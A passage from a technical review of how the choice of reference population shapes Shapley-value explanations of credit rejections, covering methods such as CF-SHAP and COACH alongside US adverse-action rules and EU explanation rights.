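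Attributions against a fixed population and global importance both depend on how common feature values are in the population, but rarity can affect them in opposite directions. As bankruptcy flags become rarer, the flagged applicant's attribution approaches the full −200, while the flag's global importance approaches zero. If half of all applicants had a flag, a flagged applicant's attribution would shrink to −100 and the flag's global importance would rise to 100.

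Averaging over a population can also give attributions to features that the model does not use for the person. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this for models that apply different formulas to different cases. Suppose a lender's model counts savings only for applicants without a mortgage, who are 60% of the population, and mortgages and savings are unrelated. One applicant has a mortgage, and their savings would be worth 50 points more than the average under the formula for applicants without one. In half of the possible feature orders, the calculation adds savings while it is still drawing mortgage status from the population. Savings therefore gets an attribution of ½ × 0.6 × 50 = 15 points, although this applicant could empty the account without changing the score.

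Amoukou and Brunel treat such an attribution as an error, but it is defensible as a comparison with the population, because the scores of most references do depend on savings. If all the references had mortgages, the attribution to savings would be zero.

### Who needs global importance

Developers and the validators who check a model before a lender uses it are responsible for its behaviour across all applicants. They want to know which features the model relies on most, whether those features make sense and whether they still work after deployment.

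An explanation of one decision is too narrow for these purposes, and some global methods produce no individual explanations. A permutation test, one of the methods Covert and colleagues classify, shuffles one feature's values among the people in a dataset and measures how much the model's errors grow.

Individual attributions can also help with monitoring once a developer combines them. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes a hospital model that predicts how long procedures take. In one test, the researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not apparent in the model's overall error, but when they divided the error among the features, the contribution from one of the room labels changed visibly at that point.

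Ranking features by the average size of their attributions can mislead developers too. Scientists and other users often discard features with low global importance, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) explain in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They constructed a model with two features whose data lie on a ring. The first feature has an attribution of exactly zero for every point on the ring, so its global importance is zero, yet the model's output depends on it. This is possible because the composites often lie off the ring, where the model's designer can choose outputs that make the first feature's attributions cancel to zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a low average does justify dropping a feature if the developer first shuffles each column of the data separately, then computes and averages the attributions on the shuffled data.

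That guarantee concerns the model's predictions over a population, so it is of little use to someone with an unusual record. A developer who removed the bankruptcy flag because of its attribution score of 7.84 would barely change most applicants' scores but would raise a few by 200 points. For a rejected applicant with a flag, a list of the model's most important features might put utilisation first and omit bankruptcy. The list would describe the lender's model accurately but leave out the reason for this rejection.

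Auditors may need information about individual decisions as well as group averages. A difference in acceptance rates between men and women can show that a hiring system has a problem, but it does not identify the people the system treated unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a candidate who scored 28.1 and was unsuccessful. Neutralizing the features that stood in for protected characteristics raised the score to 66.3, enough to advance. The largest contribution from these features, 9.83 points against the candidate, came from one that stood in for being female. An auditor could use this to reopen the decision, which a figure for the whole group would not allow.

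Some methods work with groups, which fall between one person and the whole population. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, group people by their attributions to find those who received the same prediction for similar reasons. Merrick and Taly instead group the references with which a single person is compared.

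Amoukou and Brunel go further and replace the individual attribution with a group average. They measure how much each feature improves the prediction for each case, group the cases in which the same features help, and give every member the group's average. This would help a flagged applicant if the algorithm grouped people with bankruptcies separately, but in a larger group the average could hide the flag again.

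## Comparing rejected applicants with accepted ones, and what the law asks

A lender can make its explanations more relevant without building a new reference population for each person. It can compare everyone it rejects with the same population of accepted applicants. The official commentary on US credit law describes a comparison much like this as one way to choose the reasons a lender gives for a rejection, so the choice of population is partly a legal matter.

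### Four fixed populations of successful applicants

A developer can define success by what people did or by what the model decides. If success means repaying, the comparison population is the people in the training data who are recorded as having repaid. It includes some people the model would reject and omits people the model accepts but who defaulted. It also tends to omit anyone the lender turned down in the past because, as Sudjianto and Burakov note, lenders usually observe repayment only on loans they made. Comparing an applicant with people who repaid explains why the applicant's score is worse than theirs, which is not quite the same as explaining why the lender refused the loan.

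If success means acceptance, the population consists of everyone whose score passes the threshold $\tau$. For a model that predicts default, these are the references with $f(R) \le \tau$. Each of them has a better score than the rejected applicant, so the attributions add up to a disadvantage in every one-to-one comparison.

Many accepted applicants pass easily, so a developer may prefer to compare rejected applicants only with those who barely passed. Sudjianto and Burakov use references whose scores satisfy $\tau - \delta < f(r) \le \tau$, where $\delta$ is the width of the band. A narrow band keeps the references close to the threshold but leaves fewer of them.

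The smallest population is a single approved profile. It may be a real applicant or an artificial one, such as the median of every feature, provided the model accepts it. A single profile also takes the least computation, because each coalition needs only one model run.

### The Lending Club borrower

Merrick and Taly compared their high-income borrower, who had a default score of 0.28, with accepted applicants, assuming that the lender accepts 15% of applications. A positive number in the table counts against the borrower.

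| Reference population | Average score | Recent accounts | Address | Debt ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only the number of recently opened accounts and the address seem to matter when the borrower is compared with all applicants, but all five features count against the borrower when the comparison is with accepted applicants. Merrick and Taly conclude that the usual comparison, with all applicants, would have misled a reader into thinking that credit score, income and debt ratio were unimportant for the rejection.

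The averaging rule from earlier shows how this happens. If a lender accepts a share $a$ of its applicants, then

$$\phi_i^{\text{all}} = a\,\phi_i^{\text{accepted}} + (1-a)\,\phi_i^{\text{rejected}}.$$

With $a = 0.15$, the comparison with accepted applicants has a weight of 15%. If the comparisons with rejected applicants add nothing, the debt ratio's attribution shrinks from 0.03 to 0.0045, which rounds to zero. A lender that accepted 95% of applicants would not have this problem, because almost everyone in its full population would be an accepted applicant.

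The differences in the table are small, but they are not sampling noise, since the 95% confidence intervals are below ±0.001. Recently opened accounts rank first in both comparisons, and the change matters more lower in the ranking. When rejected applicants are compared with accepted ones, the debt ratio comes third. In the other comparison, three features tie at 0.00, so a lender that has to name four reasons could not choose the third and fourth.

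### Passing scores, different people

Albini and colleagues' objection to fixed populations still applies to accepted applicants, who may have far better scores than the rejected person or very different features. Comparing the person only with applicants who scored just above the passing score excludes those with far better scores, but the remaining applicants may still have very different features, because applicants can reach the same score in many ways.

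In the loan example, the rejected applicant has a six-year-old account, 60% credit utilisation and an income of $50,000. Suppose the applicants who barely passed have, on average, nine-year-old accounts, 50% utilisation and incomes of $42,000, and that their mean score is 332 against a threshold of 330. Compared with them, the applicant gets −30 for account age, −20 for utilisation and +8 for income. Compared with the similar accepted applicants, whose mean score is 335, the applicant gets 0, −50 and +5. The main reason for the rejection changes from account age to utilisation, although the two groups have nearly the same mean score.

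Sudjianto and Burakov found a reversal like this in a simulation of credit records. One rejected applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and used 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then narrowed the sample to passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, and credit use contributed most. This one simulated applicant shows that the reversal is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

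### The two comparisons in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision or notice of the right to obtain them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the duty to 1976 amendments and say it was meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate, because they must explain themselves, and to help applicants see where they fell short, so they can improve or correct an error.

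*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender may not omit a principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. If a single factor such as bankruptcy triggers an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that factor. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

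For lenders that use credit scores, the comment describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. That average covers either all applicants or only those "at or slightly above the minimum passing score".

Each method corresponds exactly to a reference distribution if the score is a sum of points. Write $g_i(x_i)$ for the points that an applicant receives for factor $i$. The difference from the average is

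$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[g_i(R_i)\bigr],$$

which is the Shapley value of factor $i$ for such a model. The distribution $D$ is either the whole applicant population or the band of people who barely passed. When factors interact, a factor no longer has points of its own to average, and Shapley values are one way to extend the calculation.

The two methods can produce different notices for the same person. In the loan example, the comparison with all applicants gave +10 for account age, −20 for utilisation and −5 for income, so the notice would give utilisation and income as the reasons. The comparison with people who barely passed gives account age as the main reason, followed by utilisation, even though account age counted in the applicant's favour in the first comparison.

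A rejected applicant would have trouble noticing this. The comment allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", because a notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "income" without mentioning the comparison group or the size of the shortfall. Comparing a rejected applicant with all applicants is a particular problem when the lender would reject the average applicant, because the comparison can omit the factor that separates the rejected applicant from accepted ones.

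The comment also accepts any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. That leaves some room for a comparison group chosen separately for each applicant, but it doesn't settle how similar the results must be. In the loan example, a comparison with similar accepted applicants would yield only utilisation as a reason. Both official methods also yield utilisation, but each adds a reason that this comparison doesn't support.

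### Choosing reasons with one approved profile

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure, developed at the US bank Wells Fargo, for explaining why a complex model rejected an applicant. The procedure compares the applicant with one profile that the model would approve. The calculation, called baseline Shapley, is the single-reference attribution described earlier. Nair and colleagues measure the score in log odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default, because credit models usually have a simpler form on that scale.

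Mathematically, any approved profile can serve as the reference. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly choose one with values near the best possible, and suggest that percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the point on the decision boundary nearest to the applicant, which would show the smallest change sufficient for approval. But the boundary is estimated from data, and a reference that differs between applicants may be hard to explain to customers. A fixed profile avoids the problem of explaining different references, which helps a lender that has to defend thousands of notices.

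They demonstrated the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers with ten features. The model was a neural network constrained so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. It rejected anyone with a default probability above 0.25. The approved profile had the 75th percentile value for each feature and a default probability of 0.016. The table shows how two rejected applicants differed from it in log odds. Positive numbers count against the applicant.

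| Group of features | Applicant with 0.294 risk | Applicant with 0.858 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Overdue accounts and amounts | 0 | 4.476 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | −0.018 |

Grouping features matters when a notice gives only a few reasons. Three of the ten features measured overdue debt, and without grouping they would have taken three of the top four places for the riskier applicant. Switching the whole group at once also avoids composites that combine, say, several overdue accounts with no overdue amount.

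However, the approved profile is so safe that most of what the method explains for the applicant with a risk of 0.294 has nothing to do with missing the threshold. In log odds, the applicant is at −0.88, the threshold is at −1.10 and the profile is at −4.12. The applicant missed the threshold by 0.22, but the attributions divide the whole gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the profile. About 93% of that gap lies beyond the point at which the lender would have approved the application. The leading reason, a short credit history, is also one that the applicant can change only by waiting.

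Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval threshold. An adverse action notice has to explain why the lender rejected someone instead of approving them, and one of the two official methods already uses people who barely passed as the reference. This also better serves the notice's educational purpose, because it shows where the applicant fell short of qualifying rather than of excelling. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, although their demonstration used a different one.

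### Other ways to rank the reasons

Agreeing on the reference doesn't settle which reasons belong in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues study faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents a model's behavior for a particular input. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues worked backwards from the reasons Nair and colleagues' procedure selects to see which measure it implies.

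Suppose a notice $N$ names $k$ of an applicant's factors. Pick a group $G$ of factors, replace their values with those of the approved profile, and record how far the score falls. Also record what share of the named factors is in $G$. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when $G$ contains more of the factors it names:

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{G \sim \kappa}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus G}),\ \frac{|N \cap G|}{k}\right).$$

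Here $s$ is the score in log odds and $x^{\setminus G}$ is the applicant's record after the replacement. The weights $\kappa$ are larger for groups that contain very few or nearly all of the factors. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this correlation ranks notices of a given length in the same order as the average baseline Shapley value of the named factors. Choosing the largest attributions therefore applies one particular standard of faithfulness, and a lender needs a reason to prefer it to others.

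In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Baseline Shapley gives credit history and utilisation 2 each, so a notice that lists the two largest factors names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or utilisation alone would remove the full 4. If the utilisation figure were an error in the applicant's file, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

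Shanklin and colleagues discuss two other measures, which rank the possible notices differently. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the named factors take the reference's values. Sufficiency measures how well the named factors support the original score when all the other factors take the reference's values. The table applies both measures to the example. Higher numbers are better in every column.

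| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley value | Fall after replacing them | Excess risk they sustain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 2.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley average and sufficiency both put delinquency and inquiries first, although they disagree about second place. Comprehensiveness puts delinquency and utilisation first. For an applicant looking for something to correct, comprehensiveness seems more useful here, but it can fail in other cases. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, replacing only one leaves the penalty in place. A ranking by individual replacements would then give neither factor any credit for the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no universal rule, and the official interpretations do not say how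 a lender should divide joint effects either.

### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB had also issued guidance on how these duties apply to modern models. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms still owe applicants accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms for adverse action notices. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) lists both among 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025.

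The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the CFPB said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. The documents were non-binding, so the regulation and its official interpretations still apply. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

On 22 April 2026, the agency made a larger change by amending Regulation B itself. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendment removed the "effects test", which had allowed challenges to lending practices with discriminatory effects even without discriminatory intent. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programs for disadvantaged groups. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date.

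Shanklin and colleagues note that the amendment left in place the notice requirement and the interpretations they rely on. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the amendment on 29 October 2026. Their suit challenges the removal or narrowing of three protections, so its outcome should not affect a lender's duty to give reasons.

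### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law does not specify a comparison group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it permits them, Article 22 gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, and legal scholars have argued for years over whether that right is legally binding. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) takes the view that people cannot contest a decision effectively unless they understand it.

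State and colleagues used nine questionnaires and six interviews to ask legal experts about several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including SHAP values. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of them complied with the GDPR. The experts' opinions depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. With so few participants, the study is better evidence of what lawyers look for than of how a court would rule.

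The EU's AI Act explicitly gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Since the right applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect before the first of those dates.

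Article 15 of the GDPR already entitles applicants rejected by an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

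The Court added that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It gave this as an example of adequate information, not a requirement, and did not prescribe any attribution method or reference population. An attribution alone does not supply that information, even when every reference is an accepted applicant. In the loan example, the −50 for utilisation compares the applicant with similar people whom the lender accepted. The applicant would learn more from being told that a utilisation of 40% instead of 60%, with everything else unchanged, would have raised the score to exactly 330 and secured the loan.

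## How a comparison group is built for each person

A lender that compares a rejected applicant only with people who barely passed still has to choose which of those people to use. In the loan example, comparisons with two such groups produced different main reasons for the same rejection. To make this choice, the lender can use a procedure such as CF-SHAP, by Albini and colleagues, which searches for similar accepted people separately for each applicant.

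### The CF-SHAP algorithm

CF-SHAP can use any technique that produces several counterfactuals for one person. In their main tests, Albini and colleagues used the applicant's nearest accepted neighbours in the training data. The calculation then has four steps.

1. Among the training points that the model accepts, find the $K$ closest to the applicant. The main tests used $K = 100$.
2. Give each of these points a weight of $1/K$. Together they form the reference distribution $D_x$, which belongs to applicant $x$ alone.
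3. Compute ordinary interventional Shapley values with $D_x$ as the reference distribution.
4. For each feature, record whether the average reference has a higher or lower value than the applicant. Albini and colleagues call this direction the derived trend.

The first step needs a measure of distance. The tests converted each value to a quantile, the share of the training population at or below that value, and added up the differences over all features:

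$$d(x, r) = \sum_i \bigl|Q_i(x_i) - Q_i(r_i)\bigr|.$$

If a quarter of all applicants have a credit utilisation between 35% and 60%, the gap between those two figures adds 0.25 to the distance. Quantiles put years, percentages and dollars on one scale. They also make a $10,000 difference in income count for more in the middle of the range, where many people are, than at the top. But this distance gives every feature equal weight, even one the model ignores.

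Albini and colleagues chose neighbours over more elaborate techniques partly because neighbours are real people. Many counterfactual generators produce implausible examples, and few can produce several counterfactuals for a model built from decision trees. The researchers searched at most 10,000 randomly chosen training points. That was about 1% of the 961,326 training loans in the Lending Club data, so closer accepted borrowers probably existed outside the sample. The search adds little computing time. An explanation for a home-equity applicant took 0.65 milliseconds, compared with 0.60 using a fixed sample of 100 accepted applicants.

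The number of neighbours, $K$, determines how personal the comparison is. If $K$ equals the number of accepted applicants in the training data, all rejected applicants get the same references, and CF-SHAP becomes the fixed comparison described earlier. If $K$ is 1, the explanation depends on the peculiarities of one accepted applicant.

### A worked example with three neighbours

The rejected applicant in the loan example has a six-year-old account, 60% utilisation and an income of $50,000, and scored 290, below the threshold of 330. Suppose $K$ is 3 and the search finds the three accepted applicants below, who are the "similar accepted applicants" of the earlier comparison. Positive attributions count in the rejected applicant's favour.

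| Reference | Age, utilisation, income | Score | Account age | Utilisation | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | 6, 30, 40 | 340 | 0 | −60 | +10 | −50 |
| Second neighbour | 5, 35, 50 | 330 | +10 | −50 | 0 | −40 |
| Third neighbour | 7, 40, 45 | 335 | −10 | −40 | +5 | −45 |
| Average | 6, 35, 45 | 335 | 0 | −50 | +5 | −45 |

Utilisation is the main disadvantage in all three comparisons. The zero for account age is the average of 0, +10 and −10, so with only one neighbour, account age could help the applicant, hurt them or make no difference.

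An attribution of −50 for utilisation does not tell the applicant whether to raise or lower it. The derived trend fills this gap:

$$\tau_i = \operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D_x}[R_i] - x_i\bigr).$$

The function sgn keeps only the sign of the difference. For utilisation, the difference is 35 − 60 = −25, so the trend is "lower", which is sensible. For account age, the difference is zero, so the trend gives no direction.

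For income, the difference is 45 − 50 = −5, so the trend is again "lower". A lender that printed a trend next to every attribution would be telling the applicant to earn less, which is absurd advice because the lender adds a point for every $1,000. The formula for the trend compares the applicant's income with the neighbours' average and ignores how the model uses income. Albini and colleagues prevent this bad advice in their tests with a separate rule. They assume that people change only the features that count against them, and income counts in this applicant's favour.

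The rule does not catch every failure. Suppose a model accepts short and long loans but rejects those in between. An applicant who wants a three-year loan may have neighbours who were accepted for one-year and five-year loans. The length of the loan counts against the applicant in every comparison, but the neighbours' average is also three years, so the trend is zero.

### What CF-SHAP keeps and what it loses

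CF-SHAP changes only the reference distribution, so the attributions still add up to the applicant's score minus the average reference score. In the example, this total is −45, close to the 40 points by which the applicant missed the threshold.

The total is close to the shortfall only if the neighbours' scores are close to the threshold, but near neighbours can have much better scores. Albini and colleagues tried a variant that moves each neighbour in a straight line towards the applicant until it reaches the edge of acceptance. In the loan example, the first neighbour's utilisation would rise from 30% to 36% and its income from $40,000 to $42,000, giving a score of exactly 330. With the third neighbour adjusted the same way, the attributions are +0.4, −44.5 and +4.1, which add up to −40. In the tests, the variant brought the average reference to within about 0.08 of the threshold in log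 odds, but the adjusted references are no longer real applicants.

CF-SHAP lacks a form of linearity. When the reference distribution is chosen independently of the model, the attributions for two models add up to the attributions for the sum of the models. This does not hold for CF-SHAP because an applicant who is a counterfactual for one model may not be one for another.

Suppose a lender has two scorecards that each give one point per $1,000 of income. An applicant needs 60 points to pass the first, 70 to pass the second, and 130 to pass their sum. A rejected applicant earns $50,000, and the only other people in the data earn $60,000 and $70,000. On the first scorecard, the nearest person who passes earns $60,000, so income's attribution is 50 − 60 = −10. On the second, the nearest person who passes earns $70,000, so the attribution is 50 − 70 = −20. On the summed scorecard, the other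 two people score 120 and 140, so only the person earning $70,000 passes. Income's attribution is therefore 2 × (50 − 70) = −40, not the −30 obtained by adding the first two attributions.

Albini and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable result of fitting the comparison to the decision. A fixed population of accepted applicants has the same problem, because the model determines who is accepted. Software can still add up the contributions of a model's trees, because the references stay the same once the search has found them.

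### References that depend on what the person wants

CF-SHAP gives two applicants with identical files the same comparison group. Watson (2022) argues in *Rational Shapley Values* that they may need different ones because the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. In his method, a person, perhaps with an analyst's help, describes several possible comparison groups by specifying for each an outcome to compare with, any features to hold fixed, and how the other features may vary.

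For each group $D$, the algorithm computes Shapley values $\phi_D$ and estimates how useful they would be:

$$r(D) = \max_a \sum_h p(h \mid \phi_D)\,u(a, h).$$

Here $a$ is an action the person could take, $h$ is a possible outcome, $u(a,h)$ is how much the person values that action and outcome together, and $p(h \mid \phi_D)$ is how likely the person thinks that outcome is after seeing the attributions. The algorithm returns the explanation with the highest $r(D)$. Since few people can put numbers on their preferences, Watson also allows them to rank the explanations informally.

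Ruth, a hypothetical loan applicant, has a predicted chance of success of 73%, but the lender requires 74%. The average prediction is 70%, so a comparison with everyone would explain why she did better than average. She wants to buy a house soon and would rather change the terms of the loan than save more. Watson therefore compares her with successful applicants who have similar demographic characteristics. The largest attribution against her is 0.168 in log odds, for her age, which she cannot change. The length of her loan, about double the group's average, counts against her by 0.115. The loan amount counts slightly in her favour, although it is also above the group's average. Ruth could therefore try a shorter loan, or choose another comparison group if a shorter loan would be too hard to repay.

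In another example, two patients have identical medical records and a high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert does not want to give up bread and pasta, and Ernie does not want to give up meat. With the references chosen for Bert, body mass index gets an attribution of 94.9 and blood pressure 29.2, compared with 42.6 and 66.9 with those chosen for Ernie. Bert's explanation points towards a low-fat diet and Ernie's towards a low-carbohydrate one, as each would prefer.

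This flexibility in choosing a comparison group makes it easier for people to find the explanation they were hoping for. Watson replies that some groups will be empty, that very small ones will give unstable results, and that people who state their choices openly will find it harder to cheat. The first two points offer little protection in a large dataset, where many groups have plenty of members. Openness helps more, because a critic can then try other groups.

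Albini and colleagues object that the method gives no concrete guidance on which groups to try. Watson leaves the choice open on purpose because it depends on the context. A lender that sends out thousands of notices does not know what each applicant wants, so the method seems better suited to an interactive tool than to a letter.

### Similarity measured by tree leaves

Many credit models consist of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sends an applicant through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf, and the leaf adds a number to the score. Sudjianto and Burakov use the leaves to choose similar references. Their measure is the share of the $T$ trees in which the applicant and the reference reach the same leaf:

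$$\operatorname{sim}(x,r) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[L_t(x) = L_t(r)\bigr].$$

$L_t(x)$ is the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$, and the bold 1 equals one if the two leaves match and zero otherwise. Suppose a model has three trees with one question each: whether the account is at least six years old, whether utilisation is above 50%, and whether income is at least $45,000. The rejected applicant from the loan example answers yes to all three. The third neighbour is the most similar because it shares two of the three leaves with the applicant, while the others share only one each.

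Sudjianto and Burakov start with the applicants who passed by no more than 0.3 log odds and take the 50 who share the most tree leaves with the rejected applicant. This measure ignores features that the model does not use and differences that no tree splits on. But it depends on the trained model, so retraining can change an applicant's references even if nobody's finances have changed. The search also needs enough people near the threshold. In the simulated data, more than 2,000 people had passed narrowly. In real home-equity data, only 45 to 76 had, and each comparison used 30 of them, which leaves little room to choose the closest matches.

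Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, uses the leaves for the attribution as well. The method, COACH, finds one accepted applicant to compare with the person and takes the difference between their leaf values in each tree. Trees in which they share a leaf contribute nothing. COACH assigns each remaining difference to the feature tested where their paths first split, and the feature totals add up exactly to the gap between their scores.

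The accepted applicant is a reference distribution with one member, although Luzio describes the explanation as having "no reference distribution chosen". The attributions add up exactly to the gap, but each one may not predict the effect of changing its feature. In one example, use of revolving credit accounted for 2.26 of a 2.73 gap, yet changing that feature alone would have moved the score by only 1.11.

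COACH favours references that share many leaves with the applicant, are close in the original features, and differ mainly in ways the applicant could change. When Luzio picked an arbitrary accepted person instead, the model still accepted at least 96.5% of the resulting profiles, about as many as with COACH's references. Copying the important values from any accepted person is usually enough for acceptance, but using a similar person makes the list of changes shorter.

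### One counterfactual and the path to it

With a single counterfactual as the reference, the Shapley value splits any joint effect of several features equally among them. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) instead splits it according to how the output changes on the way to the counterfactual. The method divides each feature's change into $m$ small steps, treats every step as a separate player, and adds up the shares of each feature's steps. Each feature still gets full credit for the effect it has alone.

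Suppose a model's output is $x_1x_2^2$ and both features move from 0 to 1. Changing only one leaves the output at 0, so the whole increase of 1 is a joint effect. The ordinary Shapley value, which is the case $m = 1$, gives each feature 0.5. As the steps get smaller, the shares approach 1/3 for $x_1$ and 2/3 for $x_2$, because the output is twice as sensitive to $x_2$ when both move together. The model in the loan example is linear, so it has no joint effects and the number of steps makes no difference.

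Belahcen and Mussard tested the method on a rejected applicant in the German Credit data. One counterfactual raised the applicant's score by 0.66. Dividing the changes into five steps increased the checking account's share of that gain from 0.33 to 0.44 and reduced credit history's share from 0.18 to 0.09. Credit history fell from second place to third as a result. Using five steps changed the order of the features for 17 of 138 applicants.

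Changing how joint effects were split never changed the main reason, but changing the counterfactual sometimes did. Three search techniques each found a successful counterfactual for the same applicant. The checking account contributed most in two of them, and a different feature contributed most in the third. The method also relies on the search technique to exclude changes that the applicant could not make.

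### Generated references

A search can construct counterfactuals that match no one in the data, which is useful when the lender has accepted nobody similar. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) uses such a search to build reference distributions. A developer chooses a target output, and the software takes the training points whose outputs are closest to it. The software then makes several slightly altered copies of each point and searches from each copy for an input that produces the target. The search can keep chosen features unchanged and the others within set limits.

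These references are counterfactuals, but every applicant can get the same set because the software picks its starting points by their output, regardless of who the applicant is. Starting the search from the applicant's own file would make the references specific to that person.

Geada and colleagues value the method mainly because it gives the comparison a clear meaning. They suggest comparing a loan applicant with a "perfect candidate" who is certain to be accepted. This comparison is easy to explain, but it has the same drawback as the very safe profile in the Wells Fargo procedure.

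### Choices the methods leave open

Each method automates part of the search for references but leaves other choices to a developer or user.

| Method | What makes a reference suitable | References per person | Other choices by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-SHAP | Close in feature quantiles | 100 in the main tests | Search technique, any features that must match |
| Rational Shapley Values | Fits the person's description | Everyone who fits | Candidate groups, matched features, preferences |
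| Shared leaves | Same leaves in many trees | 50, or 30 in small data | Width of the passing band, grouping of related features |
| COACH | Shared leaves and close features | 1 | Safety margin, distance penalty, which features can change |
| Aumann-SHAP | Depends on the search technique | 1 | Search technique, score that counts as success, number of steps |
| TrustyAI | Output near the target | Set by the developer | Target, unchangeable features, limits on the rest |

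The choice of features that must match can change an explanation. Suppose the lender in the loan example compares the applicant only with people whose accounts are no older than the applicant's. The third neighbour drops out, and the attributions change from 0, −50 and +5 to +5, −55 and +5. If the accounts must be exactly the same age, only the first neighbour remains, and the attributions are 0, −60 and +10.

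Exact matching on account age guarantees that the feature gets an attribution of zero. This can be useful when an applicant wants advice and cannot change the feature. But it is a serious fault when the applicant wants to know why the lender said no, because the lender has ruled out one possible reason before making the comparison. A search for close neighbours can also rule out a reason, even without a matching rule, if those neighbours share the applicant's disadvantage.

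## How much the reference population matters in experiments

The reversals described so far come from constructed examples and a few chosen cases. Two experiments measured the effect of the reference population on many people. One measured how often changing the population changes the main reason for a rejection, and the other estimated whether acting on the new reasons leads to acceptance with less effort. Both used samples of 50 or 100 references. Sampling alone can reorder features, so part of any difference may be noise.

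### How often the main reason changes

Sudjianto and Burakov counted the changes among simulated credit applicants. They generated five datasets of 300,000 records each from a known formula for default risk, and trained a model made of decision trees on each dataset. Each record had six groups of features: revolving credit (such as credit cards), delinquency, the age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, instalment loans and public records. The simulated lender rejected the riskiest 20% of applicants, and the researchers explained 400 of these rejections in each dataset.

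Each rejected applicant received two explanations, both comparing the applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. The first used a random sample from a fixed population, everyone who had narrowly passed. The second used the 50 narrow passers who shared the most tree leaves with the applicant. In each explanation, the main reason was the group of features with the largest attribution against the applicant.

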